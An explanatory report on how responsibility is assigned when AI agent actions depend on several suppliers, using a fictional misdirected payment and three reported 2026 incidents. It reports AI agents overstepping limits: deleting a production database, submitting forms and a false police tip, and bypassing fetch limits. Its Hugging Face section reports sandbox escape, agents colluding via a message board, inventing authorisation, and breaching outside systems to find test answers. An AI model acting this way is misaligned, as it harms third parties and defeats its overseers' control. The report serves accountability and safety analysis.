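# Who is responsible when an AI agent's action depends on several models, APIs and data sources

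## What goes into a single agent action, and who is behind each part?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans steps, acts through tools, observes the results and repeats until a task is done. Organisations already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. A single action, such as a payment from a company's bank account, may rely on models, programs and data from half a dozen firms. If the money goes to the wrong place, someone has to find out what failed, and someone has to take responsibility. IBM's *Accountability of AI agent actions risk for AI*, an entry in its catalogue of AI risks, says responsibility is hard to assign because agents are complex and interact with many outside resources, tools and other agents.

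### How an agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns text. If the text is a message for the user, the cycle ends. Otherwise, it is a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or fetch a file. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the program does, then adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, and the user may read only the final message.

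In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reduce the cycle to three steps (plan, act, observe) and do not count software without it as an agent. They use "planning" to mean that the model's output resembles what a person would write when planning, without implying that the model has understanding or intent.

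Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and illustrates them with an expense claim. The model reads the receipts from a business trip and decides what to do with them. The harness holds instructions and guardrails, such as a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. The tools include the expense software, which the agent needs to file the receipts. The environment is the product and computer where the agent runs, and it determines which files and systems the agent can access.

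Definitions of "harness" vary. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) applies the word to all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and affects the outside world. Reid and colleagues use it only for the program that runs the loop, and call the added tools and memory a scaffold. "Orchestrator" is a more useful word for questions of responsibility. It means the model and surrounding software that decide which other models, tools and data sources to use.

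Many of those tools and data sources run on somebody else's computers. The orchestrator reaches them through an API, an interface through which one program requests data from another or tells it to do something. Often a piece of software called a connector translates the orchestrator's requests into the form the API expects and passes the replies back. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such links, and servers that follow it can supply tools to many different agents. Bolin explains that Codex confines its own command tool to a restricted area of the machine but leaves tools from outside servers to enforce their own guardrails. An outside server can also change its list of tools during a conversation, so the tools in use may differ from the ones somebody approved.

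A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and every round of the loop lengthens the prompt. When the prompt nears the limit, the software replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Summaries tend to keep the task and lose the conditions attached to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, placed standing instructions in long histories and found that the summarising programs they tested kept 17 percent of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the setting. In a separate experiment, they told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction.

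That experiment imitates a real case. Summer Yue, whose account Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, gave an agent the same sort of instruction, which the agent lost when a very full inbox triggered compaction. Larger models have this problem too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on long tasks and also examined compaction in real coding sessions. There, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They point out that an agent can re-read its files from disk, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is gone once a summary omits it.

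### The misdirected payment

The following case is fictional, though none of its faults is exotic.

A finance manager authorises an agent to pay approved invoices under €50,000. The agent depends on five outside suppliers. Supplier A provides the orchestrator, and B provides the model that reads invoices. C runs the supplier registry, which holds the bank details of the firms the company pays. D provides the connector to a service that scores how well an account number matches the name of its supposed holder. E provides the payment API.

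An approved invoice for €38,000 arrives, and B's model reads it correctly. The orchestrator requests the payee's bank account from C's registry, which returns an outdated one. The orchestrator then sends the name and account number through D's connector to the scoring service, which correctly computes a low score, but the connector drops the score from the reply. The orchestrator's working context initially contained an instruction to hold any payment with a low score, but the instruction was lost when the context was compacted during the long run. So the orchestrator calls E's API, and E's system executes the payment as instructed, sending €38,000 to the wrong account. The manager sees only the line "Invoice paid, €38,000".

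Restoring only one of the two lost safeguards would not have kept the money from going to the wrong account. If D's connector had passed on the score, the orchestrator would still have had no instruction to act on it, and if only the instruction had survived, there would have been no low score to trigger it (assuming it covered low scores but not missing ones). Of the three repairs, only a correct account number from C would have been enough by itself. An engineer who fixes the connector and reruns the job will see the money go to the wrong account again, and may well wrongly conclude that the connector played no part in the failure.

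### Who controls what

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sorts the parties behind an agent by what each controls. It records the discussions of a working group of over 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives. The table below condenses the group's working list and applies it to the misdirected payment. It also adds a row for the authoriser, the person who signs off on an agent inside the organisation that uses it, because the group's list has no separate entry for that person.

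| Party | In the misdirected payment | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | B, and whoever trained the orchestrator's model | Training, safety tests, stated limits on use | Users' prompts and actual uses |
| Tool provider | C, D, E and the scoring service | The tool's code, access rules and security | When an agent calls the tool, and in what context |
| Platform provider | None named; A's product may run on one | Terms of use, choice of models and applications to host | The agent a customer builds |
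| Orchestration provider | A | Routing logic, default guardrails, error handling | The workflow a customer defines and the outside tools it connects |
| System builder | A, or the company's own engineers | Assembly of the parts, added instructions, features for human approval | The deployer's reliance on the results, and the quality of its data |
| Deployer | The company that owes the €38,000 | Permissions, oversight procedures, choice of task | Design flaws and outages in other firms' tools |
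| Authoriser | The finance manager | The mandate: approved invoices, under €50,000 | The inner workings of anything from A to E |
| End user | Accounts staff who work with the agent | Prompts, monitoring, approval at set points | Design flaws and outages |
| Affected third party | The payee | Its own information; complaints and claims afterwards | Every decision along the chain |

The group calls its categories archetypes, and one organisation can fill several of them. For example, a model developer that sells a finished agent to consumers is also its system builder. A role can also be split between organisations. IMDA notes that one company may supply a tool and another the layer that connects it to agents. This is why the scoring service and D's connector are separate items in someone's accounts, and the finance manager may well not know about them. The payee can also contribute to an error.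 The group lists wrong information from a third party among the possible errors, and if the payee changed banks without telling anyone, C was not at fault for its registry going out of date.

Along the chain from model developer to deployer, control over the model falls as knowledge of its use grows. The developer shapes the model's general behavior but has little idea what anyone will use it for. The deployer knows exactly what a wrong account number costs but cannot alter the model, the registry or the connector. It does have some control over how its own rules take effect. The group observes that many agent systems combine a model's choices with fixed code, such as access rules on tools. A €50,000 ceiling can be written into fixed code so that no summary can alter it, but the instruction to hold low-scoring payments was only a sentence in a prompt.

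### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who was responsible for the payment?" can mean at least four things: who caused it, who deserves blame, who owes an explanation, and who must pay for any loss. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws similar distinctions, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, between causal responsibility, the duties that come with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility.

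An actor is causally responsible for an event if it is one of the causes, even a minor one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing for this with the NESS condition, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. To apply it, we find a group of conditions that together guarantee the outcome and check whether they would still guarantee it with one removed. If they would not, the removed condition is a cause. The more obvious test, whether the loss would have happened anyway, misses some causes of the misdirected payment. Removing either D's fault or A's would not have prevented the loss, so that test identifies only C. NESS includes A and D as well. Given the rest of the set-up, an out-of-date account and a missing score are together enough to misdirect the payment, but neither is enough alone. The same is true of an out-of-date account and a lost instruction. But NESS also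 includes E, which made the transfer, the manager, who authorised the agent, and even B, since there would have been no payment without a correct reading. NESS therefore identifies contributors, but their shares of the fault must be calculated separately.

Blameworthiness depends on what people knew or had reason to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If they had no reason to expect one, it is doubtful that they are blameworthy, even though they clearly caused it. The finance manager is in a similar position, unless something had warned her that the agent could lose its instructions. Supplier A has a weaker excuse. Wang and colleagues found that extracting standing instructions into a separate list and attaching the list to each summary raised retention above 90 percent without changing the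 model or the summariser. A company that sells orchestrators and ignores such a remedy is open to criticism, even though its omission made no difference by itself in this run.

The duty to explain comes with a position, even if whoever holds it did nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails on it, just as managers answer for the people who work under them. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI in bail decisions, cites David Shoemaker's division of moral responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. The duty to explain is closest to answerability. When the payee calls to ask where its money is, the finance manager or her company owes it an answer, but she has only one line of text to go on, and the facts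 are at A, C and D.

Legal liability means that the law can require someone to pay compensation, obey an order or undergo punishment. It can exist without blame, as in strict liability, where the claimant need not prove fault, and vicarious liability, where one party is liable for another's conduct, typically an employer for an employee. The literature is less clear on whether it can exist without causation. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), which uses the same four types, allows that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the outcome. Porter and colleagues and the Singapore group both rule out liability for the agent itself, since no legal system treats it as a person.

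Liability for the misdirected payment depends on contracts and the country's compensation rules. The company could plausibly have to pay the correct payee and then try to recover €38,000 from its suppliers. In that case, C's fault would have mattered most to the outcome, A's would perhaps have been the most avoidable, the manager would owe the explanation, and her employer would pay first.

### Finding the step and finding the person

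Investigators of a failed run have two things to trace, and Reid and colleagues give them separate names. Causal attribution establishes which step or component brought about the outcome. Principal attribution establishes which person or organisation authorised the component that acted. (A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts.)

An organisation can identify which component went wrong without knowing whose authority it was using, or the reverse. In the misdirected payment, the company knows that the finance manager authorised the agent, but not which step went wrong. Suppose its engineers then trace the bad transfer to one agent, which logs in through an account that four departments share. They have found the component but cannot tell whose authority it was using. Reid and colleagues describe two other ways this can happen. An agent may serve several people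 without records showing who asked for which task, or the organisation's identity system may never have linked the agent to an owner. They think existing technology can close all of these gaps.

Causal attribution is harder. The record of the run may have gaps, or it may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from the interaction of many actions that were each reasonable, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. They think better record-keeping solves the first two problems. They are clearly right about gaps, but rather optimistic about a complete record that nobody can interpret. They also call it trivial to identify the agent behind an outcome when there is only one agent. That is true, but it barely helps an investigator in the case of the misdirected payment, because the single agent is made of parts from five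 companies and three of those companies had a fault.

The Singapore group distinguished a practical problem of evidence from a problem of principle. In many cases nobody can establish the full facts, because the inquiry would cost too much or take too long, or because the facts are trade secrets. The problem of principle arises when the facts are known but it is still unclear who is to blame, or in what proportion.

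In the misdirected payment, the evidence is split among three parties. C has the history of the registry entry, D has the connector's logs, and A has the summary that left out the instruction, if A kept it. None of them has much reason to volunteer what it holds. The group disagreed about how new this problem is. Some members said that courts have always dealt with missing proof and shared fault, and would adapt case by case. Others thought that the technical difficulty, and the gap between what a supplier and a claimant can know, made AI agents a uniquely hard case.

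Even if all three suppliers opened their files and everyone accepted the account above, a problem of principle would remain. C's entry was the first error. A's orchestrator was the last point where anything could have stopped the payment. D broke a check that, as things stood, would not have stopped it. The manager deployed the whole chain without being able to see into it. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about who should bear the €38,000, and a more detailed log would not bring them closer to agreement. Legal rules can help more, because they can make some of the missing evidence unnecessary. The Singapore group discussed presumptions that shift the burden of proof, and forms of strict liability under which the victim could claim from one designated company, which would then have to recover the money from the others.

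## What has happened when such actions went wrong?

Enough evidence has been published to reconstruct three incidents from 2026. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company that depended on several outside suppliers. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police during an automated test. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic and OpenAI were running models they had built themselves, so they depended on outsiders far less than PocketOS did, but PocketOS found out what its agent had done much sooner.

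### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept the company's data with Railway, a cloud provider. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays Crane's post about the incident. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a Railway volume (a unit of storage) with a single API call. The volume held the production database, which customers used to run their businesses.

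Crane had traced the loss to that call by the next day. At least five things contributed to the loss: the model's choice of action, Cursor's safeguards, an access token, the design of Railway's API and the handling of backups.

Crane and Railway agree that nobody had asked for a deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote a long confession saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not read Railway's documentation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. This caution seems right, because a model composes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may be plausible without describing what led to the command. An engineer with the trace can check whether the agent opened the documentation, but not whether it "guessed".

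Cursor's role is the least clear. The confession mentions principles the agent had violated, which suggests that the rules against destructive commands were written in a prompt, like the instruction to hold low-scoring payments in the misdirected payment case. If any other safeguards were switched on, they didn't stop the command.

The agent also needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file on the machine. According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and had not realised that it could also delete storage. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that Railway offers tokens at several levels, from a whole account down to one environment within one project, and that this one covered the whole account. Railway's system would presumably have rejected the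 call if the token had covered only staging. Crane demanded tokens that customers can restrict. Railway already offered them, but Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

Railway's API then deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Someone deleting it in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, so a customer who knew Railway mainly through the dashboard had some reason to expect the same from the API.

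Crane and Railway differ most over the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so the call had wiped them too. The newest full copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the old API route made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway separately keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the data, though Abdelwahab does not specify from which copy. Crane had no way of knowing that the data had survived, and he spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

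At PocketOS, unlike in the misdirected payment, almost any single fix would have prevented the loss. The company would have kept its database if the agent had stopped to ask, if the token had covered only staging, or if the API had waited 48 hours before deleting it. Each party can therefore truthfully point to something another party could have done. Both sides agree on the sequence of events, except about the backups, so the main difficulty is deciding on what principle to assign responsibility.

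Crane spoke of "systemic failures" and blamed Railway's design more than the agent. He also pointed out that Railway was encouraging its customers to use coding agents. Abdelwahab describes an agent that drifted from its task and an old part of the API that lacked protections Railway had built elsewhere. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* also faults PocketOS for using an agent with access to live infrastructure instead of confining it to a test environment. This is fair, although Crane had given the agent a staging task and the token gave it access to production. PocketOS can also be faulted for having no recent backup outside Railway.

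On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered. Railway changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make it clearer what each token can do. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, the two suppliers closest to the agent's decision.

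### Anthropic's tests on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several occasions when Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. The models ran commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

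In several cases, a model treated a step as less final than it was. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises two of them. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had been told to stop before the final submission but submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The website's designer had decided which click was final, much as Railway had decided that deletions through its API were final.

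Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-documented case. Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. The message claimed that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

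The people who set up this test knew that the agent would be acting on live pages, and they had tried to limit what it could do. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, an ABC News story carried by The Pulse of NH, quotes the rules, which told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out sending a form, though one could argue that a false murder tip is destructive. Anthropic classes most of the actions in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That label fits the police tip badly, because the model met no obstacle on the page and no explicit rule against sending the form. Retraining the model to give up sooner would not obviously have prevented the tip.

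Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police had not noticed the tip until then. They searched the website's records and found it marked as spam, so it had never reached an investigator. In a statement, the department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detecting the tip, because nobody at Anthropic had recognised what was in the transcript, even though the company had it all along and did not need to request it from a supplier.

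Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, the impact was limited because a spam filter that Anthropic did not run caught the message. The police have not explained why the filter caught it. The department agreed that its safeguards had limited the effect, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person who knew something about a killing.

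The false tip caused no damage that needed repair. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic stopped the automated test when it discovered the tip. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring catches such actions, and it is changing the training environments that reward working around restrictions. It also built measures to detect and block the behavior, which blocked every reported case in the company's tests. Those results are reassuring about the cases Anthropic already knows of, but less reassuring about future cases in which someone's instructions leave a different gap.

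### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never meant to release. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they reached the internet through another company's package-management software, which OpenAI hosted, and used the same software to leave each other messages. They then looked for test answers on other companies' systems.

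At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Dubach (2026) adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they reached five customer datasets, which appeared to relate to benchmark material, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped to users. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents also used accounts on four other services. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

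OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the package software. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software, which happened to wipe the message board. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the board or what it meant. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. As with the misdirected payment, the evidence was split, but here it was between two teams within OpenAI.

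OpenAI also had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behavior during the investigation.

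Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible and had reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had made substantial progress on causal attribution because it had detailed evidence of the intruder's actions, but principal attribution came only on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

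In that announcement OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. The two accounts are compatible under OpenAI's later timeline, in which an internal alert went off on 19 July and investigators connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. So OpenAI did find the activity through its own monitoring, but three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

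Even with the logs, it is hard to identify the step that caused the breach. Agents passed on discoveries, credentials and requests, which OpenAI believes gave them capabilities well beyond those of any one agent. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent paused over whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, noting in its reasoning that authorisation had arrived, although no person had given any. If the log had recorded only "authorised", an investigator would have looked for a human decision that did not exist.

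The task and the software around the model also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had read online about a stricter grading rule, which OpenAI's version of the test did not use. When OpenAI later reran such tests with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Since parts outside the model had such a large effect, the model alone is a poor explanation for what happened.

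OpenAI blamed its own training, missing monitors and slow escalation of early warnings. It did not blame Hugging Face or the maker of the package software, although the agents had exploited unknown flaws in both companies' systems. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI, which says the suit is without merit.

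Hugging Face had already begun containment and forensic work when OpenAI contacted it, and the two companies then investigated together. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package software to its maker and restricted access to the research model. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one. In July, somebody restarted the evaluations without knowing what a colleague had seen in May. Such a rule would at least identify who was responsible for asking.

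### The cases side by side

| | PocketOS | False police tip | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | PocketOS | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Outside parts | Cursor, Claude, Railway | The police website | Package software, Hugging Face, other online services |
| What the deployer had missed | How much the token allowed | That its rules permitted sending forms | That agents were online and cooperating, though one team had seen signs |
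| Who noticed first | Crane, by the next day | Anthropic, after 72 days | Hugging Face, before OpenAI |
| Where the blame went | Crane: mostly Railway. Railway: the agent and its own old API | Anthropic: mostly the model's persistence. Police: Anthropic | OpenAI: its own training, monitoring and escalation |
| Who repaired the damage | Railway, with stopgap work by Crane and his customers | No repair needed | Hugging Face, then both companies |
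| Main change | 48-hour delay on API deletions | No live internet in internal evaluations, for now | Compulsory monitoring, rules for stopping runs |

How quickly a failure was discovered depended more on how much it hurt, and whom, than on whether the deployer relied on outside suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI had the models, the harnesses and the transcripts, yet they were not the first to notice. A missing production database is hard to overlook, and a company's security staff will probably notice an attack on its servers. A form that ends up in a spam folder bothers nobody. The misdirected payment would also be easy to miss, because the money leaves the account as expected and the manager reads "Invoice paid". The payee would probably be the first to notice, some weeks later.

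Repairs fell to whoever controlled the damaged system, whatever their share of the fault. Railway could restore the database, and Hugging Face could secure its servers. These repairs and the changes each company made afterwards do not by themselves show an admission of guilt. Railway changed its API because that was the part it could change. Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as admitting some culpability, which may be right, but a company can also fix a weakness that it does not think it was obliged to fix.

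### What the public record leaves out

Three cases are too few to show how often agents fail or which component is usually at fault. Two of them come from tests inside AI companies, and OpenAI's test used weakened safeguards, so they are a poor guide to what would happen in an accounts department.

Most of the evidence also comes from interested parties. The three incidents here are known largely from what the companies chose to publish, whereas a tribunal examined the wrong advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, and federal investigators examined the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car. Crane wrote his first post as a customer who believed his data was gone. About two days later he wrote that he had always loved Railway's service, although nothing about the cause had changed. Railway used its own post to advertise its agent tools, claiming that an agent using one of them cannot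 go rogue. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and gave less detail, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is defensible, but outsiders cannot check the word "minimal" except in Philadelphia, where the police issued their own statement. The OpenAI case has had more outside scrutiny, because METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour.

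Companies can miss incidents even when they search their own records in good faith. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a different set of events, in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. It published that result on 9 September and discovered the police tip nineteen days later. Victims can't be relied on to report incidents either, as CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents had not detected the intrusions before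 Anthropic contacted them.

Small commercial failures are probably the least visible. A company that sends €38,000 to the wrong account has reasons to settle the matter quietly with its suppliers and no obvious reason to publicize it. Published cases are also biased towards failures that somebody managed to reconstruct, as happened with all three of these incidents. Failures that nobody could trace would leave much less to publish, so these cases cannot show how common such failures are.

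## Why can the person who authorised the agent not see which step failed?

Crane could trace PocketOS's loss within a day because one API call had caused it and his own company's token had made that call possible. Tracing the misdirected payment is harder for the finance manager, because three of her agent's five outside suppliers had a fault and she sees only "Invoice paid, €38,000". Six obstacles keep her from seeing more, and most would remain even if every supplier were honest and helpful.

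### Approval comes before the choices

The manager gave general approval for paying approved invoices under €50,000. The orchestrator selected the account to pay and the lookup in C's registry later, during the run, so she did not approve either one specifically.

Conventional risk assessment does not account for this. Reid and colleagues explain that an assessor normally examines each new activity before deployment, with its scope written out in full. Nobody can write out the full scope of an agent with a broad remit, and the agent may behave differently on two identical runs. Many agent projects never get past the experimental stage because assessors refuse to sign off on behaviour they cannot characterise. The usual workaround is to narrow the agent's permitted actions until conventional assessment can cover them. The €50,000 ceiling does some of that, but it limits the size of a payment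 and not how the agent arrives at it, so a €38,000 payment to the wrong account would still be within the ceiling.

The companies involved can also vary from run to run. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes software assembled from services that different companies operate, where the output of one service can determine which service receives the data next. In the paper's example, a service that detects a face in a video triggers another that identifies the person, which may trigger a third that raises an alert. The full chain may become apparent only after it has produced its result. This is routine for an agent, because the model picks a tool in every round of the loop. Even a complete list of possible suppliers would not have shown the manager which ones took part in this payment.

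Reid and colleagues mention two possible ways to adapt risk assessment. The agent could submit its plans for approval, though this causes its own problems when requests pile up. Or the organisation could treat the agent like an apprentice and widen its remit as it builds a record of good work. They add that an AI, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held answerable. A good record would also have been little help here, since nobody could tell from a hundred correct payments that the payee had closed a bank account to new business last week.

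### No single log holds the decision

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs to know what each component received, what it did and what it passed on. Reid and colleagues observe that when several agents share a task, this information lies scattered across their separate contexts, and no single log captures the whole chain of reasoning. The misdirected payment involves only one agent, but its evidence is scattered in much the same way between the agent and the services it calls:

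| Log | What it shows | Does it look like a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| C's registry | A request for bank details and a complete reply | No |
| Scoring service | A name, an account number and a low score | No, low scores are a normal result |
| D's connector | A reply coming in and a reply going out | Only if D logs both and someone compares them |
| A's orchestrator | An account number, a reply without a score, a summary without the hold instruction | Only to someone who knows what is missing |
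| E's payment system | A valid instruction, carried out | No |

The lost score shows up when someone compares the scoring service's log with A's. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a similar division in fraud detection, where a model scores each transaction and a separate rule decides what to do with the score. Suppose a transaction scores 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for human review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. The investigator has to find out whether the score was wrong, the threshold was wrong for that kind of transaction, or the two worked badly together. The model's log and the rule's log may come from different subsystems, with different formats and retention periods.

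Solozobov also lists six groups of information a good decision record should contain, and argues from analysis, not a survey of working systems, that a purely rule-based system supplies five of them by construction while an agent supplies none. "None" seems too pessimistic for the manager's agent, since A can log every tool call and its result. But a complete log at A would still lack the score, because the score never reached A.

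### Each company's records stop at its own boundary

People who study accountability have long worried about the problem of "many hands", where it may be impossible to hold any one person responsible for an outcome because many people contributed to it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that modern software makes this worse. A vendor used to combine other people's components into a finished product and hand it over. Now each supplier keeps running its own part and rents out access, so nobody has the whole product in one place.

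They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in such a chain beyond which a participant cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but it may know nothing about the connections beyond that. The manager's company knows about D, but the scoring service is one step further away, behind D's connector. If C buys its bank details from a data broker that collects them from somewhere else, the account number could have gone out of date three steps away, at a firm the manager has never heard of.

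Suppliers have a horizon too, so C does not know that an agent will send €38,000 based on one registry entry. Cobbe and colleagues point out that companies may not know what information to keep if they don't know who they may have to account to. When C corrects the entry, it might well overwrite the old account number and unintentionally destroy the evidence. The paper doesn't measure how far companies can see, but its argument probably applies even better to agents than to the fixed applications typical in 2023.

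Reid and colleagues describe a different limit, which they call cross-organisational opacity. An organisation cannot inspect the design, settings or running state of another organisation's agents, and the two organisations' logs, identity systems and monitoring are separate by default. This can block an investigator even when they know exactly which companies took part. The manager can know that D supplies the connector but be unable to read D's log. Reid and colleagues write about agents dealing with other agents, but a registry or a connector is just as closed to outsiders.

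They regard this as an infrastructure gap that organisations can close by agreeing on, for example, compatible signed logs. That seems right in principle, but A, C and D would have to cooperate, and one customer may not have the leverage to make them. Cobbe and colleagues note that a large provider depends very little on any single customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for critical functions.

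### Meaning gets lost between components

A handoff is the point where one component passes data, instructions or control to another. D's connector lost the score at a handoff. A missing value is the easiest kind of loss to catch if the receiving software requires a value.

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a travel assistant. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent as a plain sentence that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent makes assumptions that are usually correct, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a structured form, it would have found two empty fields and asked for the missing details. In the case of the misdirected payment, a compulsory field for the score, enforced in fixed code, would have stopped the run even after the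 orchestrator had lost its instruction.

Forms do not catch a value in the right field that means something else. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations can interpret a field called "deadline" or "authorised" differently. Units cause the same problem. Suppose the connector had passed on the score, but the scoring service used a scale from 0 to 100 and the orchestrator expected a number between 0 and 1. The orchestrator would have treated a score of 12, a poor match, as higher than a perfect score. Each component would have worked correctly according to the scale it used, and neither would have reported an error.

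C's stale entry is even harder to catch because the account number has the right format and belongs to a real account. Nothing in the number shows that the payee has stopped using it. The date the entry was last confirmed might show this, if C stores that date and the orchestrator checks it.

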